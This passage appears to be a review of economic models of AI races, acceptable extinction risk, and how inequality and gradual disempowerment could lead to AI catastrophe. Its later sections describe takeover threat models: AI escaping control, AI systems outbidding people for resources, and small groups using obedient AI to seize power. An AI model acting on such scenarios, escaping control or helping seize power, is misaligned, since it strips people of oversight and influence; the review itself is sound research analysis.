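Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer.

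When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. This rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, and progress continues largely because computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

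Gan separates two reasons why racing labs go faster than the common rule allows. First, they compete for the prize, since a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader. Second, each lab counts only its own share of the danger, a third when there are three labs, although a catastrophe would ruin all of them. How much of the extra risk comes from competition for the prize depends on which reason Gan removes first and on how dangerous full-speed development is.

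| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two reasons reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its chance at the prize. In the more dangerous case, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all the danger from its own research first lowers it to 33%, so removing the contest afterward can achieve much less. The averages are probably the fairest figures to quote. On those figures, the contest seems to matter a lot but to account for less than half of the risk if the danger is nearer 25%.

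In the model, a less unequal prize would also lower the risk. In the main case, the winning lab ends up with four times as much as each loser. If it got only twice as much, with the rest of the contest unchanged, the labs would cut their research share from 50% to about 8%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If it got ten times as much, the labs would put as much into research as the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81%.

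The risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

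In Gan's model, open source has the surprising effect of slowing the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier, and with no way to get ahead they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Equal capability is the most dangerous situation in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team can still win by cutting corners, but Gan's labs cannot win by speed because they share what they find. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which brings back part of the contest, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The hazard in Gan's model is meant to represent AI that escapes control, so it leaves out people who might use openly available systems to do harm.

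The risk falls less when one lab slows down alone than when all labs follow a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If it led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster.

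These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of contest that would lead them to do so. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest gives that result.

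When Gan removes the contest first, the share of the gap it explains falls from 69% if the assumed risk at full speed is 25% to nothing if that risk is about 12% or lower. AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10% in surveys that Gan cites. The risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates because nobody slows down, but a reader who thinks even a full-speed race is fairly safe should give the contest result little weight.

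### Rivals who can watch each other

In most of the models so far, developers choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to what the other has done. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's top speed is 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a catastrophe could end both firms' profits at any moment. Otherwise there is no danger.

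A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a rate β. What the firms do depends on the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time once they run ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
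- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather go slowly, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. At a hazard above 1, the leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. So a greater danger restrains these firms, contrary to Tan's result. The danger in this model depends on how far the leader has got, so a leader becomes safer as soon as it slows down. Tan's players can't make themselves safer by holding back, because somebody else will deploy if they don't.

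In this model, cooperation also closes the capability gap. Once the firms trust each other to hold back, the leader eventually stops and lets the other catch up, and then they advance together at the speed of safety research. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the gap because their teams cannot see a rival speed up and respond. A wide gap might therefore be safer if developers work in secret and expect one final sprint, while equality might do no harm if each could quickly detect and respond to the other speeding up. Even then, the firms have to start close enough to safety, because the leader prefers to race permanently if safety research is too far behind.

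Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If new models stay hidden for six months and g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of hazards, a long enough delay makes secret racing so tempting that cooperation fails, provided that the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator track what companies have developed internally. Information helps here because it lets firms detect and punish a rival that has broken an agreement, whereas Armstrong finds it dangerous because teams that learn a rival is close cut their safety.

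The cutoffs also suggest that some kinds of prize sharing can make cooperation harder. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety, and a scheme protects the loser by cutting β from 1 to 0.5 but leaves α at 2. The lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a hazard of 0.6, firms that could have cooperated before now can't, because advancing together has become more profitable. If the scheme also reduced α to 1.5, the lower cutoff would return to 0.5 and the upper one would fall from 1 to 0.75, which would rule out all-out racing at a hazard of 0.9. A scheme may need to reduce what a firm gains by getting ahead as well as what it loses by falling behind.

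### Would sharing work in practice?

A windfall clause is only a promise, and the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that firms have a lot to gain from finding a way to make the promise binding. They also show that firms rarely want to leave the clause once they learn who is ahead, but this result applies to firms that are still racing and still benefit from one another's caution. A firm that has already won no longer gets that benefit, so it has more reason to keep the money.

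Doubt weakens a pledge even if the winner would have kept it. In the example with e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, suppose each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner will honour a pledge of half the prize. The risk of disaster is then about 68%. It would be 75% with no pledge and 55% if everyone trusted the pledge, so the doubted pledge achieves only about a third of the reduction in risk that a fully trusted one would.

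It also matters who controls the donated money. A company's profits normally go to its shareholders, who include pension funds and may include the executives of rival companies. If the profits go instead to a charitable fund controlled by the winning company's chief executive, that person gains an enormous budget for favourite causes, while rival executives who own shares in the winner gain less from its success. Both effects widen the gap between winning and losing for the people who decide how much care to take.

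The windfall model leaves this out because it assumes that winners and losers value the donation equally. Suppose instead that the winner's chief executive values controlling the fund as much as keeping the money, while the rivals think the fund's spending would be as bad as a disaster. Pledging half the prize would then raise the risk in the example from 75% to about 78%. If the rivals disliked the fund only as much as they dislike the winner's profits, the pledge would have no effect. A fund that all the competitors controlled jointly would be less likely to have this problem.

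Some prizes are also hard to share. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided like money, which is reasonable for profits. But if two governments are racing for military dominance, it is unclear what half of that dominance would be, or why a promise of some of the income would make the loser feel safe. An agreement to share income could leave most of the enmity between them in place.

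All these models are about inequality among the racers, and none includes the incomes or wealth of ordinary citizens. Tan's equal split would remove the suicide region just as well if it were a contract between two billionaires as if it divided the prize among millions of households. In the windfall model, a donation to the poor makes the race no safer than a donation to opera houses if the firms like both equally. An increase in income tax would matter only if it affected who could afford to enter the race or how much the racers wanted to win. The models therefore support sharing the prize of an AI race, with the reservations above, but they do not directly support the claim that a smaller income gap in the wider society would make AI safer.

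## Economic models of who would accept the risk of extinction

Other models omit racing and calculate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the potential benefits of advanced AI. In most of them, a benevolent planner decides for a society of identical people. Everyone in that society is equally wealthy and gains equally from AI, so the results need some adjustment before they can be applied to inequality.

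### Growth and the value of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the society should keep running the AI as long as 1% × v is less than 10%, or until v reaches 10. A standard American value for a life is $10 million, or about $250,000 for each year that a 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they would give up more of it for another year of life.

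How fast v rises depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish, which economists measure with γ. Let c be consumption relative to today's average. If γ is 1, wellbeing is 6 + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the danger is 2% a year, the planner never starts in either case, because v is already above 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

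Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts AI and faces the whole danger at once or continues to grow at 2% a year. The highest risk that the planner would accept is:

| Returns to consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish slowly (γ close to 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Diminish faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
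| Diminish faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, the prospect of even infinite wealth hardly increases the risk of extinction that people would accept, but the prospect of longer lives increases it a lot. This is because extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would destroy.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They consider an AI that takes over important decisions from people and then either serves them well or causes their extinction. In their main case, where γ is 1.5 and a successful takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If γ is 1, the limit is about 45%.

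The 0.28% limit depends on a very high value of life. Growiec and Prettner count life at subsistence as worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is hard to believe. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Using Jones's figure of 6 instead of 430 in their main case raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The result still depends heavily on γ, but 0.28% is probably far too low an estimate of the risk an average person would accept.

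A planner who goes ahead with AI should also pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes a one-off risk of 1% over the next decade, up to half of which could be removed by spending. People give up consumption now for a better chance of staying alive, but each further cut hurts more than the last, which limits how much they give up. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

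All three papers treat society as one average person when they calculate these figures. Growiec and Prettner mention a planner who cares only about the worst-off person, but they leave aversion to inequality out of their calculations. Jones does not work out who should pay for the safety spending. He does note that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

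### Longer lives and the cost of waiting

The benefit that matters most in the table is also the centre of the argument by Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people who are already alive and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if

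(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk of extinction below 97% is worth taking. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is often better than either because safety research can reduce the danger, although people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

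In this model, diminishing returns apply to years of life, since a person may value the next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now. This makes waiting more attractive. In a version where life after superintelligence is twice as good and people discount the future at 3% a year, diminishing returns raise the best delay for a starting risk of 20% from zero to about a year. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can test the real system. He does not treat this as a policy recommendation, because a badly run pause could make things worse.

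Bostrom discusses differences in age, health and poverty, but he leaves out who would profit from superintelligence. Considering ten people instead of one average person helps show what that omission can hide.

### Ten people and one owner

The following example is an illustration, with values borrowed from Jones. Ten people each consume 1 unit, and a successful AI would add 10 units. Each person values life now at 6 and death at 0. A gamble is worth taking for a person if the chance of survival times the value of life afterwards exceeds the value of life now. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

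1 − (value now)/(value after).

Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit and value life at 6 plus the natural logarithm of their consumption, and AI would add 10 units in total. If one owner takes the whole gain, the owner consumes 11 units, values life at about 8.4, and accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/8.4, or about 29%. The other nine gain nothing and accept no risk. If the ten share the gain equally, each consumes 2 units, values life at about 6.7, and accepts a risk of up to about 10%.

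| Highest acceptable risk | Logarithm: owner takes all | Logarithm: equal shares | 7 − 1/c: owner takes all | 7 − 1/c: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 29% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| Each of the others | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| A planner who adds up all ten lives | 4% | 10% | 1.5% | 8% |

Sharing makes the owner less willing to take the risk and everyone else more willing, so its effect on safety depends on who decides. If the danger is 20% and the owner decides alone, sharing prevents the launch. If the danger is 5% and the group votes, sharing causes the launch, because nine people who would have refused now agree.

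Jones's planner accepts a certain risk because everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. The planner's row implies that the same planner should accept less risk if a few people took most of the gain. In the example, an owner who takes the whole gain will run about seven times the risk the planner would allow, while an owner with an equal share accepts the same risk as the planner. Equal sharing therefore removes the owner's reason to take risks that are bad for the group as a whole, though it doesn't always reduce risk.

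Partial sharing may not make the owner much more cautious. Suppose the danger is 5% and the owner needs five more votes for a majority. The owner could win those votes by giving each voter about 0.37 units, which together is less than a fifth of the gain, and would still accept a risk of up to 27%. Similarly, a company might win public support for going ahead by offering a small dividend, without becoming much more cautious itself.

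### Poverty, wealth and age

Unlike real people, the ten people start out equal. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. If γ is 2 and AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, a person with half the average consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 4%, compared with about 1.7% for someone with average consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice the average. But poor people have this reason to gamble only if the growth reaches them. Otherwise they are in the same position as the nine who gain nothing.

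This suggests that equality could also affect the risk through voters. In most countries, the person in the middle of the income distribution has a below-average income. A policy that raised that person's income towards the average would give them more to lose, which might make voters more cautious if they were the ones deciding about AI. This reasoning doesn't show how people on different incomes actually feel about AI, which surveys can measure.

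The same reasoning implies that billionaires should be the most cautious people. When γ is 2, someone who consumes 1,000 times the average has a wellbeing of 6.999, and no fortune can raise it above 7, so that person should accept at most about a one in 7,000 chance of dying to become richer. This weakens the idea that owners will risk human extinction for money. Existing wealth makes an owner more careful, but a larger share of the prize makes the same owner willing to accept more risk.

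But owners may have other motives, such as living longer. Bostrom mentions glory and influence as reasons to want AI sooner, and some owners may think the danger is small. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people's public behaviour suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They use the cases where γ is 1 or less partly to represent such people. Taxing these people's fortunes would do little to change their choices if they still controlled the technology and wanted it for reasons other than consumption.

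Age and health also matter. If AI would add 20 years to anyone's life, a person with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left would accept up to 25%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore wait less. This egalitarian argument for taking more risk with AI is a serious challenge to the assumption that concern for the poor always favours caution.

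The argument depends on the worst off receiving the treatments. If only rich people could afford them, a sick person in a poor country would share the danger and gain little. People's wishes may also differ from what the model implies. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, and that people disagree about the danger. Häggström, aged 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he fears an AI catastrophe may kill him before he is 65, and calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent.

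### Consent to a shared risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Unlike surgery, which a patient can refuse, a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather live out the years they have.

Whoever makes the decision bears only a small part of the possible loss. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a person who could cancel a new model that has a 1% chance of being an existential threat. They value humanity's future a lot, but not ten times more than their career, so they go ahead. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, even though they value their own survival. In Tan's race example, a planner who counted both players' losses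 would wait until the value of AGI exceeded 220, compared with 120 for one player alone. Counting bystanders' losses too would raise the threshold further.

One remedy would be to require the consent of everyone at risk. Nobody can compensate people after extinction, so the owner would have to promise them a share of the gains if things went well. In the ten-person example, this rule would block every launch that benefited only the owner, but allow one with shared gains and a risk of up to 10%. But among billions of people, somebody would always refuse. A veto for everyone would also let healthy people delay a possible cure for people who are dying, and Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

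A majority vote avoids the veto but can override the people who have the most to lose. It may also reflect voters' desperation. In the logarithmic version of the example, a person who starts with half a unit would accept a risk of about 17% for a share of one unit, while someone who starts with a full unit would accept 10%. Voters in a very unequal world could therefore approve a gamble that they would reject if they were less poor. Because poverty affects what people agree to, an offer to share the gains afterwards would not be enough to make the vote fair.

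Future generations cannot vote, and Bostrom's calculation gives them no weight. Even a little concern for them can change how much it is best to spend on reducing the risk. When Jones counts one future generation the size of today's population, the best amount rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%.

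## Scenario studies of AI widening inequality and weakening human control

Some researchers describe a catastrophe in which people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their work. The models of AI races and of acceptable risk all include a moment when somebody builds or launches a dangerous system, but this catastrophe does not require one. The researchers use scenarios, or reasoned accounts of how events could unfold, to explore how AI itself could lead to catastrophe by widening inequality.

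This route has five links: AI replaces human labour, income shifts to the owners of capital, states and companies depend less on ordinary people, the public loses influence over AI, and safeguards weaken. At the end of 2026, there is some evidence for the first link. The second matches a real trend, though most of that trend predates modern AI. The other three are forecasts supported mainly by historical analogies.

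### Why economies and governments serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. A government needs productive taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police who will obey it.

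If machines did all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would end. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up their replacement. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not prevent the problem, because it could arise without any system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

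*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may be richer than today, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. The paper considers even the first outcome an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the second as a chain that runs from capable AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't pay for basic needs. In that chain, much of the protection has to come late, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

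### Jobs and pay

A simple model by Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, shows how the first two links could work. In an industrial economy, output is

Y = A F(K, L),

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Machines and factories multiply much faster than people do, so labour is the scarce ingredient, and average returns to labour have grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. With AGI and capable robots, output becomes

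Y = A F(K, L + M),

where M is the number of machines, counted in the workers they can replace. An employer then has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

Suppose that 60% of income goes to whoever does the work, human or machine. People's share is then 60% × L/(L + M), where L is the work people do and M is the work machines do. That is 30% when machines do as much work as people and 6% when they do nine times as much. If other capital has also grown tenfold, output is ten times as large, so people's 6% equals 60% of today's output, which is today's wage bill. Labour's share can therefore fall from 60% to 6% while wages stay the same, which would be a case of relative disempowerment. Wages fall if machines multiply faster than the other inputs to production.

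Kulveit and colleagues present a simulation in which wages first rise and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, wage growth today is not evidence against the forecast, and the forecast will be hard to test until automation is well advanced.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds from American payroll records that AI has so far not replaced workers on a scale visible across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has changed little.

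Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Both findings could be correct, because a graduate who would have become a programmer but took a job in a hospital adds to the 19% gap but not to unemployment.

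Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found almost the reverse pattern. Across 321 occupations, they detected no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the jobs where people use AI most. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. Edlich and Slok work for the asset manager Apollo, and their data end in 2025. Because one study found an effect on hiring and the other an effect on pay, it seems safe to conclude only that AI may have begun to hurt some groups of workers, especially people starting out.

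### Income shifting to owners

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the American labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The earlier figures below come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

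| Quarter | US labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

AI can't explain most of this fall. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, more than a decade before the first popular chatbots. The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg (2026) cites in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI. The share fell one point during 2026, after AI was in wide use, and Crosby notes that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter. But a few quarters are too short to establish a cause.

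Workers' real hourly pay is still rising. It grew by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.4%. Labour's share has fallen by eleven points since 2000, but American politicians still need votes and American governments still need taxes on wages. The share would probably have to fall much further to make governments less dependent on their citizens, if it has that effect at all.

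AI could also widen the gaps between countries. A country whose main advantage is cheap labour would have less to sell if machines were cheaper still. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford discussion paper, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) imagines a few companies in the United States and China supplying much of the world's cognitive labour over the internet. This is still a forecast. In the World Inequality Lab's long series, the incomes of the world's poorer half have grown faster than those of the top tenth, but the series ends in 2025, too early to reveal much about AI.

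### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues base the third link on "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that does not need to tax its citizens can ignore them and use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect, and add that AI could replace soldiers and police. A government today can't antagonise its security forces too much, and officers sometimes refuse orders, but automated forces would remove both limits.

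The analogy is reasonable but incomplete. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its schools, offices and army. No country has yet been in the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the state doesn't need its people for money, labour or force.

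Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) describes a feedback loop that could start much sooner. Inequality gives elites more influence and makes the public more discontented, which weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose job losses raise a country's Gini coefficient by 4 points, and each rise causes another half as large. The total increase is 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or 8 points. If each rise is instead a tenth as large as the last, the total is about 4.4 points, so the loop adds little. If each is as large as the last, inequality keeps growing until something else stops it.

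Researchers can test the half of the loop that leads from inequality to weaker democracy by comparing countries, but the half that begins with AI is still a forecast. In a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Bell and Korinek propose acting on both halves. Governments could fund AI that helps workers, stop taxing employment more heavily than automation, and strengthen unions. They could also finance election campaigns publicly and give citizens a direct say over parts of the budget. Bell and Korinek do not argue that the decline of democracy would lead to extinction.

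Carvalho goes further, with a scenario he presents as an unlikely but catastrophic "tail risk". Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the economy and merge with the security services. Elites no longer need workers or soldiers, so they have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. People also stop acquiring skills because they can't compete with machines, so human productivity collapses and total output may shrink.

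The scenario depends on several doubtful steps. Carvalho acknowledges that the economy would become concentrated only if the leading companies stayed well ahead of cheap competitors. The claim that elites would refuse to support everyone else is also hard to reconcile with the point by Bostrom and colleagues that generosity becomes very cheap in an enormous economy. Carvalho could answer that output might shrink, or that elites might see no reason to pay even a small cost. But some rich people already give money away without needing anything in return, so some support could continue even if elites and everyone else no longer depended on each other at all.

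### From lost influence to weaker safeguards

Even if the public lost its influence over AI, the danger would increase only if the people who kept their influence were less careful. They might be more careful, since a dictator has strong personal reasons to keep an AI system from escaping control and can shut one down without winning a vote.

There are two main reasons to expect less care. A government that depended on AI profits would lose income whenever it restricted AI, much as an oil state loses income when it pumps less oil. It might also fear falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that insist on human control to be at a disadvantage against those that don't, and they think rules limiting AI's influence are mostly stopgaps without international coordination.

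Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give examples of how present technology can shift power in this direction. In 2021, the Australian government proposed a law that would make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the companies and the government reached an agreement. AI surveillance also gives governments more information about their citizens and more power over them. Talk of an AI arms race can discourage safety precautions and cooperation between states, whether or not the fears behind it are justified.

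These events happened, so this part of the argument does not depend on predictions about AGI. They show only that companies can pressure governments and that governments can watch their citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make clear that the further step to an existential catastrophe is a hypothesis. They also set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risks, so their examples can't show whether its overall effect is harmful.

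### When concentrated power is itself the catastrophe

Inequality could be part of an AI catastrophe as well as a cause of one. If a small group used AI to take permanent control of the world, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if everyone survived. Carvalho raises this possibility when he asks who will control the people who control AI, and suggests that an AI oligarchy may not be much better than a takeover by AI.

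Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow the plotters, and officials have to keep the country running afterwards. AI could do the work of both groups, so a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company might need only a few accomplices. Because the AI systems could be working as their controllers intended, technical safety work that made AI more obedient would not prevent such a coup and might make it easier, unless the systems also refused unlawful orders.

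The danger that a small group could seize power with AI is not evidence that ordinary income inequality raises AI risk. Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 6%, and the separate risk of such a seizure is 4%. A law requiring many independent people to approve any military use of AI might reduce the second risk to 2% without changing anyone's income. A higher income tax might change neither risk. Income inequality could still contribute, for example if very rich people could buy private AI forces or the loyalty of officials, but that would need separate evidence.

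Kulveit and colleagues describe a different catastrophe, in which humans may eventually lose power altogether. Everyone could own an equal share of what remained under human control, giving a Gini coefficient of 0, while AI systems directed nearly all the world's resources. Greater equality would help only if it made people better at acting together before they lost power.

### Will owners of capital keep their power?

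People who accept that AI will replace labour disagree about what would happen to capital. One view is that existing wealth would count for more. A rich investor now has to find talented people and persuade them to help, and sometimes loses to a poorer rival who is better at it. If anyone could buy copies of an excellent AI researcher, money would buy results much more reliably. People without money would lose their best way to get ahead, which is being good at something, and whoever owned capital when AGI arrived might keep their advantage permanently.

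In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion from how wealth compounds. If one family earns 10% a year on its investments and another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything, the first family's fortune grows about sixfold relative to the second's in a century, and nearly 10,000-fold in five centuries. In their scenario, wages no longer offset the difference because nobody earns much from work. Without large-scale redistribution, the Gini coefficient approaches 100.

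In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from the assumptions but thinks they are absurd. They require people to remain the main owners of capital and to control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and they require someone to enforce property rights even over whole galaxies. If AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything. If they couldn't, Mowshowitz thinks it would be hard for them to trade or for the property system to keep working.

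History gives some support to these doubts. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. This is evidence against today's billionaires staying on top, but weaker evidence that humans in general would lose their property, because the entrepreneurs were also human.

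The disagreement affects when and how a government should redistribute. If existing owners will have a permanent advantage, the government should act before AGI, while workers can still strike and it still needs them. Giving people shares in AI companies or computing power would be safer than promising them an income later, because a future government could stop the payments.

Trammell and Patel think governments could still redistribute afterwards. Mowshowitz discusses their proposals for large inheritance taxes, a wealth tax, a minimum spending requirement for the rich and taxes on natural resources. They argue for the wealth tax on the grounds that robots work equally hard whatever the tax rate. Mowshowitz objects that taxes would still change what owners tell their robots to do. He also expects superintelligence to cure ageing, which would leave few inheritances to tax.

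If Mowshowitz is right about property, shares in AI companies would protect nobody, because a founder's billion shares would become as worthless as a worker's single share. Keeping control of AI would therefore have to come first. If people do keep control, he thinks a very small tax could give everyone great abundance, and he would not mind if somebody else owned a galaxy. He takes the objection that extreme wealth turns into political power more seriously. A small tax would do little to prevent that, even though it would pay for everyone's needs.

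Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in redistribution itself. If most people lived on government payments funded by taxes on AI, they would depend on the state, while the state would hardly depend on them. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Broad ownership might avoid some of this, since shareholders wouldn't depend on officials for their monthly income, but they would still need the state to protect their property.

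### Cheaper skills and a public backlash

AI may also narrow some inequalities. In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI, they took 40% less time on average and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those who had done worst without help improved the most. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, it could give a small business legal, accounting and programming skills that only large companies can afford now.

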